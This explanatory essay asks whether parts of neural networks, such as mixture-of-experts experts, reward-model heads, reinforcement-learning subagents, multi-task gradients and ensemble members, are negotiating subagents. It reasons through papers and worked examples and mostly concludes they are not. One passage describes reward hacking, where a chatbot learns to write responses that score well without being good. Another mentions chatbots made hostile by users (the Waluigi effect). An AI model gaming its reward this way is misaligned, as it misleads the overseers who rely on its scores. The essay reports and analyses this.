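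Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, retrained only the routers of four models to answer questions from a supplied text. On questions about altered texts, OLMoE's exact-match score rose from 28% to 76%. Some of this gain may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, but the experts had not changed. Disabling the experts that the new router used most cut the score by 73%, and disabling the same number of the old router's most-used experts lowered it less.

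### Causing a behavior and wanting it

Fayyaz and colleagues changed only how much the network used certain experts, and each expert computed the same function as before. Their results therefore show what an expert's function does when the network uses it more, not that the model contains an expert that wants to be faithful to the text.

Bai and colleagues found that, with the retrained router, attention heads in the middle and later layers gave more weight to the supplied text, especially the words that contained the answer. This is a possible mechanism that doesn't involve a goal. An expert could contribute to it by strengthening certain features of the text in the residual stream. The expert would do so whether the document was reliable or misleading, and whether or not the final answer was faithful.

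Researchers showed that the network depends on these experts by disabling them. Leverage requires that dependence, but it also requires the ability to withhold a contribution, which an expert lacks.

To show that an expert has a goal, researchers would need evidence that it keeps producing a result when its usual way of doing so stops working. For example, if an expert makes religious words more likely, researchers could freeze its weights and alter the later layers so that its usual output made those words less likely. The expert would still receive some information about the consequences, because the vectors for later tokens reflect the text so far. If its outputs then changed so that the religious words returned, and this also happened after several quite different alterations, a goal would begin to explain its behavior better than a fixed rule.

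Testing for a separate payoff would require a different experiment, in which training continues after the alteration. An expert trained only on the shared loss should learn whatever output now improves the predictions, even if that means fewer religious words. If the expert instead learned new ways to promote religious words where they made the predictions worse, that would be strong evidence of a separate payoff. Continuing to promote them as before for a while wouldn't count, since training takes time to reverse earlier learning.

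## Reward heads that disagree without negotiating

Reward heads resemble negotiators more than experts or attention heads do. An expert returns a vector, which doesn't rank anything. A reward head scores whole responses and so ranks them, and two heads can rank the same responses in opposite orders. For example, the response that scores highest for helpfulness may score lowest for safety.

### Several scores from one network

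*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, a reward model designed to be easier to interpret than models with a single score. Its 19 heads score qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the model combines these scores at the end.

All the heads share one network, an 8-billion-parameter language model with the final step for predicting the next token removed. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each head's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, using its own weights, so the shared network does nearly all the computation. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a network the preference between two responses reached half its final strength. In a reward model with a single score, this happened about 90% of the way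 through the layers. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied more across pairs of responses.

Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with the length of the response. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, just large enough to remove the correlation. A small gating network then takes the shared network's vector for the prompt alone and gives each head a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful response and a small one when someone wants help with a math problem. The final score is the weighted sum.

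Wang and colleagues first trained the heads, using linear regression to match ratings from eight datasets. They then froze the heads and trained the gate on pairs of responses labeled by which was better. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The single-score model that supplied its shared network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

Later models train more of the system at once. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a head for overall quality with scores for separate attributes, and trains both together with the shared network. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for models that process images as well as text. Its reward model returns a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score and a combined score whose balance depends on the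 user's query. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the ratings and weights for the training data. *IntelliAsk* (2026) judges research questions with a simpler design that adds up the scores from heads for effort, evidence and grounding.

Some of the vocabulary suggests negotiation. Wen and colleagues write that their method lets a model "arbitrate" between safety and helpfulness. They also tested a design in which another small network, called a "meta-voter", turns the heads' scores into a single number.

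### Two heads and two responses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the attic. Response A explains how to do it but leaves out some precautions. Response B mostly recommends calling a professional. The helpfulness head ranks A first, and the safety head ranks B first:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with safety weight 0.3 | Total with safety weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
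| Response A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Response B | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

With a safety weight of 0.3 and a helpfulness weight of 0.7, A's total is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, and A wins. B wins when the safety weight is above 3/7 (about 0.43), for example at 0.6.

The heads return the same four scores in both cases. The safety head has no information about its weight, so it doesn't concede when the weight is low or press an advantage when the weight is high.

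### What exaggeration would gain

People who disagree about an outcome often have a reason to exaggerate. To see whether a reward head has one, suppose first that developers gave the safety head 3 points if A wins and 7 if B wins. With a safety weight of 0.3 and accurate scores, A wins and the head gets 3. If the head instead scored A at 0 and B at 10, the totals would be 5.6 for A and 6.5 for B, so B would win and the head would get 7.

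If the developers also rewarded the helpfulness head based on results, it could respond by scoring A 10 and B 0. A would then win by 7 to 3. Once both heads used only the ends of the scale, the head with more weight would win every dispute. The scores would no longer show whether a response was slightly less safe or much less safe.

Training on labels removes this incentive. Suppose the human raters gave A a 3 for safety and B a 7. The exaggerated scores of 0 and 10 are each off by 3, so training would raise the 0 and lower the 10 until they matched the labels. The head's squared-error loss doesn't include its weight in the total or which response won, so training corrects the exaggerated scores just as strongly whether or not they make B win.

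Unlike an expert, a reward head has its own loss, but that loss measures how accurately the head scores responses, not whether the response it scores highest is chosen. In ArmoRM, training one head can't make another less accurate, because each head has its own weights and the network they share is frozen.

When the shared network is also being trained, two heads can pull its weights in different directions, but they can also help each other. Wen and colleagues tested their harmlessness score on pairs of responses with clearly different ratings. It picked the better response 92.6% of the time when they trained everything together, and 87.9% when they trained the separate scores first and the combination afterward. Zhang and colleagues found that joint training let a model with 7 billion parameters outperform one with 70 billion that used the same attribute ratings. Any conflict over the shared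 network would affect which scores became more accurate, but training would still not reward a safety head for making the safer response win.

Developers could also train the heads through the combined score, so that the corrections did depend on which response scored higher overall. Suppose raters preferred B, but A had the higher total. Training would then lower A's safety score and raise B's, much like the exaggeration above, but it would do the same to their helpfulness scores. This would be another shared loss, because it would correct every head toward the response that raters preferred, whichever one that head had ranked first. It could make the separate scores less meaningful, but it wouldn't train the heads to compete.

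### People who do have a stake

Unlike the heads, raters may care whether A or B wins. A rater who wants chatbots to be more cautious could exaggerate the difference in safety to help B win, scoring A as 0 and B as 10. A head trained on those labels would learn to produce similarly exaggerated scores.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem with a mathematical model in which each labeler compares pairs of responses and wants the finished system to suit their own preferences. It shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences give labelers a reason to misreport theirs. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group, for example by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

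Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if labelers can never gain by misreporting their preferences, a method's worst-case benefit to the group is at most the best possible benefit divided by the number of labelers, or 20% of the best possible with five labelers. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Under extra assumptions, taking the median of the labelers' estimated preferences nearly removes the incentive to misreport while sacrificing much less of the benefit.

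A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores may also learn to write responses that score well without being good, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues found that attribute scores helped to prevent it, since a chatbot has fewer shortcuts when its responses must do well on several qualities. Here too, a head does not benefit from having its score inflated.

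### Subagents and an arbitrator

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from "subagents", each with its own reward function and learning process. For every available action, each subagent sends a central arbitrator a Q-value, which is its estimate of the total reward it will receive after that action, with later rewards counting for less. The arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

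This can fail badly if each subagent learns as though it alone chose the agent's actions. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simple case in which an agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2, or wait. Reaching either goal ends the task. Suppose goal 1 is worth 10 to the first subagent, goal 2 is worth 8 to the second, and a reward one step later is worth 90% as much.

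| Action | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |

Q-learning, a standard method, calculates each subagent's values as if that subagent's own best action will come next. Subagent 1 therefore values waiting at 9, based on reaching goal 1 on the following step, and subagent 2 values it at 7.2, based on reaching goal 2. Waiting has the highest sum, so the agent waits. Since nothing has changed, it keeps waiting and never reaches either goal.

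The sum is wrong because it counts two futures that can't both happen. Russell and Zimdars fixed this by using Sarsa, an on-policy method, which updates each Q-value according to the action the arbitrator actually takes next. While the agent keeps waiting, no reward arrives, so each subagent's value for waiting falls. If every update fully replaces the old estimate, the values fall by 10% each time. After five updates their sum is about 9.6, so goal 1, worth 10, is now the best option. Once the arbitrator favors goal 1, waiting first is worth 9 to subagent 1 and nothing to subagent 2, so the agent has no reason to delay.

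In general, when every subagent predicts its reward from the arbitrator's real choices, their Q-values add up to the total reward the whole agent can expect, so the arbitrator is in the same position as an ordinary single learner. Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the best overall policy if every subagent has full information about the situation.

They call the first kind of learning "egocentric" and the second "empathic". They tested both in a maze game with a separate learner for each possible piece of fruit. With egocentric learners and the same 90% discount, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With empathic learners, it played almost perfectly. An empathic learner predicts a low value for actions that won't bring it a reward because that prediction is correct, not because it is giving something up for the others.

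Russell and Zimdars's subagents meet more of the conditions for bargaining than reward heads do. Their rewards conflict, since goal 1 is worth 10 to one subagent and nothing to the other. With Sarsa, each subagent's estimates also depend indirectly on the other subagents, because they affect the arbitrator's choices. But Sarsa trains a subagent to predict its reward, not to increase it. If subagent 2 reported 11 for goal 2, the arbitrator would choose that goal, and the subagent would receive 8 instead of nothing. Sarsa would then lower the estimate from 11 to 8 to match that reward. This argument does not apply to designs in which learners compete for control and keep the rewards they win.

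*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) showed how much a subagent could gain by exaggerating if it had a way to do so. A simulated rabbit had one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When the researchers themselves multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, its larger numbers dominated the sum and the rabbit's overall score fell. Performance didn't suffer when they used an arbitrator with its own reward, which learned which module to follow in each situation and ignored the size of the modules' numbers.

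Simpkins and Isbell also describe an agent as a "society" of modules and choosing an action as a social choice. They cite a proof, related to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions no rule for combining the modules' preferences can meet five reasonable conditions at once. The proof applies to combining any rankings, whether or not anyone holds them, so it would apply equally to one person ranking cars by price, comfort and fuel economy. The fact that it applies to modules therefore doesn't make them voters.

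### Bargaining over a training step

Some conflicts in machine learning are over how to change a shared network's weights during training. In multi-task learning, developers train one network to do several things, such as detecting lanes and other vehicles for a self-driving car. Each task has its own loss, and a weight change that lowers one loss may raise another. Even when the tasks don't directly conflict, the one with the largest gradient can determine almost the whole update.

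*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a player in Nash's bargaining problem. The players have to agree on a change to the network's weights, up to a fixed length. A player's utility is how much the change would lower its task's loss, estimated from the gradient at the current weights. If the players don't agree, the weights stay the same. The method, Nash-MTL, chooses the change that maximizes the product of the players' utilities.

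Suppose a network has only two weights. Moving the first by one unit lowers only task 1's loss, by 10, and moving the second by one unit lowers only task 2's loss, by 1. Ordinary training on the sum of the losses moves ten times as far along the first weight as along the second. With a step of length 1, task 1's loss falls by 9.95 and task 2's by 0.10, and the product of these reductions is about 1. With a step of the same length, Nash-MTL moves equally far along both weights, so the reductions are 7.07 and 0.71 and their product is 5.

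With two tasks, the result is the same as scaling the tasks' gradients, the lists of slopes that ordinary training adds together, to equal length and adding them. With more tasks, the calculation is harder, but the solution is still a weighted sum of the gradients. Navon and colleagues show that each task's weight, multiplied by its gain from the combined step, must equal 1, so a task that the others hinder gets a larger weight and one that they help gets a smaller weight. At each training step, the algorithm computes every task's gradient, finds weights that approximately satisfy this rule, and updates the network.

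On a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated robot, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for a basic shared model and 90% for ten separate models. On a test of predicting 11 properties of molecules, its results were on average 62% worse than those of separate models, compared with 178% worse for simply adding the losses. Nash-MTL was slow, taking about 41 seconds per episode of robot training instead of 7. Recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 8 seconds and still gave a success rate of 87%.

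Other researchers have extended the idea. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal bargaining power, for cases where some tasks matter only because they help with others. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version for training language models on several rewards at once, where helpfulness and safety could each be a player. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats Nash-MTL as one of a large family of rules for combining gradients, and proves how quickly it converges. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* also adapts Navon and colleagues' framework, using a vector for each expert in place of a task's gradient.

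Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* that Nash's solution can change when someone transforms a loss nonlinearly, for example by raising it to the fourth power, even if this preserves the task's ranking of outcomes. They propose another bargaining rule that avoids this. The simplest version scales all the gradients to equal length and adds them, so with two tasks it moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL.

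Multi-task learning may not need rules like these. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that simply adding up the losses, combined with standard techniques to stabilize training, worked as well as more complex methods or better. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about fixed weights, although searching for good ones took a lot of compute. Both papers examined multi-task methods in general, so they don't refute Navon and colleagues' particular results, but they make it harder to argue that learning tasks well requires bargaining among them.

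### Who strikes the bargain

In Navon and colleagues' algorithm, an optimizer calculates what each task would gain and solves an equation, though they write that the tasks "negotiate to reach an agreement". Murthy and colleagues describe the arrangement more accurately by including a "mediator" that carries out the bargaining strategy, although in their method the mediator does everything.

The difference matters because a real negotiator could try to influence the result. Suppose task 1 would gain most from a step due east and task 2 from a step due north. Nash-MTL steps northeast, which gives each task 71% of its best possible gain. If task 2 were a negotiator, it could claim that its best direction was northwest, and the step would then go halfway between east and northwest. Task 2 would get 92% of its best possible gain, and task 1 would get only 38%. A negotiator could benefit from lying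 about the direction it prefers but not from overstating how strongly it prefers it, because Nash's solution ignores the scale of utilities.

A task can't do this because the algorithm calculates its gradient directly from its loss. A task also can't block a step and leave the network unchanged.

A defender of the bargaining description could accept all this and reply that if two aims really conflict, and a fair rule divides the gains as rational bargainers would, that counts as bargaining even if nobody haggles. Nash's own theory leaves out the offers and refusals. A settlement negotiated by two lawyers is also still a bargain between their clients.

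The reply is right about how to judge the result. Helpfulness and safety do conflict in the wasp example, and it makes sense to ask whether a rule sacrifices one to the other. Navon and colleagues use Nash's conditions for this purpose, arguing that a good training step shouldn't leave gains unused or depend on the order in which the tasks are listed. These are good reasons to choose a rule, whether or not the tasks are players.

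The comparison with lawyers doesn't support calling the tasks negotiators. Suppose two sisters ask a mediator to divide their parents' furniture. One may exaggerate how much she loves the piano, reject the proposed division, or accept it and then keep a lamp assigned to her sister. The mediator has to allow for this because the sisters have interests of their own and can act on them. A task in Nash-MTL can't do any of these things, nor does it resist when engineers drop it from training.

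The reply would also count far too many things as bargaining. An engineer could use Nash's formula to balance a bridge's cost against its strength, but this wouldn't be a negotiation between cost and strength.

In a reward model, the conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from what people want. Users, developers and regulators may disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, and they can bargain over the ratings and the weights. Any threats or exaggeration would most likely come from these groups.

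## Ensembles and the claim that pooled distributions are subagents

Unlike a routed expert or a reward head, each member of an ensemble makes a complete prediction by itself. A set of these predictions resembles the opinions of a panel, and engineers commonly combine them with one of two formulas. The second is also the basis of the strongest mathematical case for calling the parts of a network subagents.

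### Averaging and multiplying

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of logarithmic pooling with three outcomes and equal weights:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
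| Forecast A | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Forecast B | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 67.5% | 20.5% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 15% | 10% |

With two equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each outcome. For outcome 1, the square root of 0.60 × 0.75 is 0.671. The other two outcomes give 0.134 and 0.089, and dividing all three numbers by their sum produces the last row. The calculation is easier with odds, where forecasts of 15:9:1 and 15:1:4 give a pool of 15:3:2.

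The methods differ most when one member gives an outcome a very low probability. If one member gives 0.1% and another gives 50%, the linear pool gives about 25%, but the logarithmic pool gives only about 3%, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates. If any member gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too.

One reason to multiply the members' probabilities is that this averages their evidence, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). Suppose two forecasters start at even odds of rain. One sees evidence that favors rain by 9 to 1, and the other sees nothing relevant. The logarithmic pool gives odds of 3 to 1, halfway between theirs on a logarithmic scale, and calculating it doesn't require either forecaster to prefer rain or sunshine.

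An ensemble of neural networks can use either formula. Averaging the members' probabilities is linear pooling. Averaging their logits is logarithmic pooling, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers.

### Distributions as agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference paper by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo, treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The idea comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favors and acts to make those predictions come true. A hungry agent, for example, assigns a high probability to finding food.

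An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A probability of 0.9 means a utility of −0.11, and a probability of 0.1 means −2.30. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because it is the usual training loss with the sign reversed.

Lee and colleagues combine several agents by taking a weighted sum of their utilities, as economists often do. Turning that sum back into a distribution gives exactly the logarithmic pool. Most networks that choose among options also calculate a logit for each option and convert the logits into probabilities in the same way. Any way of splitting the logits into a sum therefore describes the network's output as a logarithmic pool. Their examples include ensembles and multi-head architectures.

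The correspondence is exact for an ensemble that averages logits, but it fails for one that averages probabilities, which is a linear pool. For attention heads, it covers only the terms they add directly to the logits, and only if we hold the network's final rescaling fixed. An early head also changes what later layers compute, and that influence isn't a separate term in the sum.

### Who gains by joining

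Lee and colleagues count a member as better off in a group if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. The following example uses the construction from their proof that every member can gain. Two members have distributions over where to have lunch, and their weights are equal:

| | Pizza | Sushi | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
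| Member 2 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% |

Member 1's utilities are −0.106 for pizza, −2.303 for sushi and −6.908 for curry. They average −0.33 when weighted by its own probabilities and −0.20 when weighted by the logarithmic pool's, so member 1 gains, and by symmetry member 2 gains just as much. The logarithmic pool makes pizza almost certain because each member gives the other's second choice almost no probability. Under the linear pool the average is −0.56, so both members lose.

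Such a gain for all members is possible with any number of them if there are at least three outcomes (Theorem 9). But if each member is nearly certain of a different outcome, no choice of positive weights makes them all better off.

With only two outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain (Theorem 8). The pooled probability always lies between theirs, and a member gains only when the pool gives that member's favorite outcome a higher probability than the member does. Suppose one member gives an outcome 90% and the other gives it 60%. The logarithmic pool gives it 79%, so the second member gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25. If the members have different favorites, for example if one gives an outcome 80% and the other gives it 30%, the pool gives it 57% and both lose.

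Under linear pooling, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off, however many outcomes there are (Theorem 10). So, in this theory, an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities cannot be a mutually beneficial coalition. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of different distributions is more uncertain than those distributions are on average. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member and everyone follows it.

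This definition of benefit gives odd results for forecasters. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance, and it rains on 70% of such days. Pooling it logarithmically with a model that gives 99% produces a forecast of about 94%. The first model's expected utility rises from −0.61 to −0.41, so the definition counts it as better off. But the pooled forecast is overconfident, and its average loss against the real weather is 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the first model alone. Training to reduce that loss would push the first model away from the pooled forecast.

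The definition makes more sense for a model that is writing text, since its probabilities then determine which word comes next. But the theory's utility comes from training, which scores the model's predictions of text it didn't write.

### A product without a bargain

Logarithmic pooling looks a lot like Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a weighted version of that solution, in which the players maximize the product of their gains, each raised to a weight. With two players, the similarity is easy to see:

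Nash product: (u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

Logarithmic pool, before rescaling: p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities, d₁ and d₂ are their fallbacks, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two ensemble members assign to an outcome. If we treated each probability as a gain over a fallback of zero, the most probable outcome in the pool would also have the highest Nash product of any single outcome.

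However, Lee and colleagues define utility as the logarithm of the probability. In those units, the pool maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, which has no term for a fallback. Their theory compares each member's result in the group with what it would get from its own distribution, which resembles a fallback, but the comparison comes after the pooling and doesn't change it. In the example with two outcomes, the member at 90% loses 0.25 by joining and can't leave or demand more weight.

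A zero probability that rules out an outcome is the closest thing to a refusal, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a veto. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very low probability has almost the same effect. An ensemble member can't offer to lift its veto in return for something else, as a bargainer could, because its probability for an outcome is whatever it calculates from the input.

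Members who could choose what to report would often have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a member believes that the chance of rain is 60%, wants the group's forecast to be 60%, and knows that the only other member will report 20%. Linear pooling with equal weights averages the two reports, so the first member's best report is 100%. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) analyzes a game of this kind and shows that the equilibrium reports match the bets in a parimutuel market, the racetrack betting system in which the winners share the pot. An ordinary ensemble member would report 60% whatever the other member reported.

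Language models can also have payoffs in a pooling system if designers provide them. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, ask each model for a prediction and a wager, and use the wagers as the weights in the pool. After the answer is known, a model receives

wager × (its score − a baseline from the other models − c × wager)

where c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.5 and a model expects to beat the baseline by 0.2. A wager of 0.2 then brings an expected payout of 0.02, the highest possible, while a wager of 0.4 brings nothing. A model that expects to do worse than the baseline should wager zero, which takes its prediction out of the pool. Whatever the others do, each model does best by reporting its true prediction.

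In tests on question answering and forecasting, the method predicted about as well as systems with centrally trained weights. Its models don't make agreements, but they have separate payoffs and can stay out. You can't tell this from the pooling formula, which could be the same for an ensemble whose members have no payoffs.

### Subagents made to order

The main problem with finding subagents this way is that it yields too many. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct members (Theorem 11), and their proof shows how to construct those members.

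Suppose a network gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone wants to describe it as two subagents with equal weights. They can choose any distribution for the second subagent, say 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. To find the first, they square the network's probabilities and divide by the second subagent's. This gives 0.96, 0.28 and 0.10, or 0.72, 0.21 and 0.07 after rescaling. A different choice for one subagent leads to a different partner:

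| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First pair, subagent 1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| First pair, subagent 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Second pair, subagent 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second pair, subagent 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The first two subagents rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so the output looks like a compromise. The second two have the same favorite. Both descriptions fit the output equally well, as do infinitely many others.

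The same freedom affects who benefits. The lunch pool of 97.8%, 1.1% and 1.1% came from two members that both gained. The same pool can also come from two members that both lose, one that gives pizza only 10% and splits the rest evenly, and another that gives pizza more than 99.99%. In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that a group in which everyone gains can lose that property when someone redescribes one member as two, even though the output stays the same.

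They present the many possible decompositions as a strength, because a person may have any number of overlapping desires. That flexibility is reasonable in a theory meant to describe such a person, but it means that the existence of a decomposition is no evidence of subagents. Any two objects likewise have a joint center of mass, whether or not anything connects them.

The heads in a real network make particular contributions to the logits, which rules out most decompositions. But a researcher could still treat each head, each layer or each group of heads as one subagent. The researcher also has to choose weights, because the network simply adds the heads' terms.

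The choice of weights can change whether both heads gain by joining the pool. Suppose two heads produce the lunch pool and, with equal weights, their contributions correspond to the two members in the table. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same contributions correspond to different distributions, since a smaller weight requires a more extreme distribution to have the same effect. Head 1 still gains by joining, but head 2 now loses 0.49, even though the network is the same.

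The members of an ensemble do produce their own distributions, and the engineers who combine them set the weights. But no one has shown that a member's forecast expresses a preference.

Lee and colleagues call part of their theory a baseline for reasoning about agency and say that they are not identifying mechanisms in any particular model. The components in their mathematics need not match a circuit or a recognizable persona.

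One example of the Waluigi effect is that users sometimes find it easier to make a chatbot hostile after developers train it to be helpful. Lee and colleagues prove that if a helpful component gets more weight while the overall output stays close to what it was, some opposed component must get more weight too. They also prove that, for a small change of a given size, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful component alone. These results concern the weights of terms in a sum, so they don't require any term to be an agent.

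### Committees, markets and debates

In 2019, Wentworth modeled missing preferences as a committee in which any member can veto a swap. Such a committee can represent any set of preferences that has no cycles.

A commenter thought the idea of subagents might not add anything if nearly everything could be viewed as subagents of some kind. The commenter also suggested that claims about subagents are about a system's internal dynamics rather than its behavior. Wentworth agreed that the rules for how the subagents interact matter most.

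Another commenter pointed out a gap in the later argument about contracts. Even if a committee can represent a system, the system need not have every property that committees have. For example, a person may refuse to swap one pizza for another because comparing the two isn't worth the effort. A committee can still describe this person's choices, but there are no actual members inside the person who could sign a contract.

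Wentworth also conjectured that evolution would tend to produce this kind of behavior through actual subagents, because a committee avoids circular preferences even when one member changes. If so, looking inside an evolved system should reveal separate parts that pursue different things. This is a much stronger claim than that a committee can represent the system's choices, and behavior alone can't confirm it.

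We can learn little about the parts of a system from the formula that pools their outputs. *Machine Learning Markets* (2011) describes traders who bet on an outcome, each with their own beliefs and utility function. Depending on the utility functions, the market's prices match a weighted average of the traders' beliefs, a product of them, or a weighted median. The traders have money at stake, but a computer could get the same numbers by applying the formula to a list of forecasts.

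The opposite mistake is also possible. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026) studies five language-model agents that discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, in some runs with roles such as doctor, mathematician or careless student. It describes how each agent's beliefs change using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to study how people influence one another. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and the other agents' beliefs.

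Suppose there are only two agents, and each ignores its current belief when updating. Agent A gives half the weight to its original belief and half to B's latest one. Agent B is less stubborn and gives a tenth of the weight to its original belief and the rest to A's latest. If they keep updating until their beliefs stop changing, the average of the two final beliefs is 86% A's original belief and 14% B's. The discussion therefore gives the same result as a linear pool that puts most of the weight on the more stubborn agent.

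The model fitted the real discussions well, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. But the best weights varied from question to question, as they do in a mixture of experts, and this flexibility makes a good fit easier to achieve. The agents usually reached a consensus, often one that a few of them dominated. A classifier predicted whether an agent would become the most influential one, using features such as its initial confidence, its role and its agreement with the others. It was right 90% of the time, though with five agents, always answering no would be right about 80% of the time. An agent's confidence relative to the others mattered more than its confidence alone, which is risky when a confident agent is wrong.

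These agents read and respond to one another's arguments, which routed experts in a layer can't do. The same kind of formula describes both, but that doesn't mean they work the same way. Nor does it mean the agents were bargaining, since all five could have been trying to find the right answer.

Results that follow from the formula alone do carry over through an equivalence. Bause and colleagues use it to work out that a discussion will beat a fixed ensemble when the benefit of giving more weight to agents who are good at a particular question exceeds the loss from averaging fewer different opinions. This condition holds however the weights come about. Predictions about threats, lies or broken promises don't carry over, because they depend on what the parts can do and what those parts stand to gain.

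To tell such systems apart, researchers have to change something the formula leaves out. If Luo and colleagues raised the constant c in their payout rule, models trying to maximize their payouts would learn to wager less. An ordinary ensemble has no payouts to change. If someone persuaded one agent in a discussion to change its mind, the others might respond to its new argument, whereas changing one member of an ensemble would leave the other members' predictions the same.

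### Agency at every scale

Ngo's wider project suggests a reply. In 2025, Ngo argued that a theory of agency should be "scale-free", meaning it should apply equally well to parts of a person, whole people, companies and countries. Conflict and cooperation look similar at all these levels. A theory in which people bargain with one another but the parts of each person simply cooperate treats one level as special, and Ngo sees no good reason for that. Ngo also argues that any goal able to learn from experience will learn to win or avoid conflicts with other goals, because those goals are often the biggest obstacle to achieving it.

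This is a good reason not to rule out subagents just because they are small or inside something else, but it doesn't show that every part is a subagent. A theory of business might apply to both corner shops and multinationals without implying that each shelf in a shop is a business. The argument about learning also starts with goals that can learn from experience, and it would first have to be shown that an attention head or an ensemble member has such goals.

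Ngo's own account of coalitions, which he calls coalitional agency, also gives a reason to doubt that a weighted sum is a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake between them gets the same score. Neither case protects both people's interests, and a coin toss would leave the loser with a reason to break the deal.

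A commenter replied that a weighted sum would divide the cake if each extra slice were worth less than the one before. The commenter added that even if all slices were worth the same, the two could agree to give the cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and each might expect to do better on average. Ngo accepted these points but said the deal would still encourage each of them to lie about costs, and to back out if they learned that no more cake was coming.

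Ngo therefore proposes that subagents would agree on procedures that reward honesty, like the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In his sketch, subagents combine their predictions through a betting market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on which values to pursue. He describes the work as vague and tentative. If he is right about what strategic subagents need, the sum at the end of a neural network would suit them poorly, because it would give each one a reason to exaggerate. Networks can work well with a plain sum because training corrects any contribution large enough to increase the shared loss.

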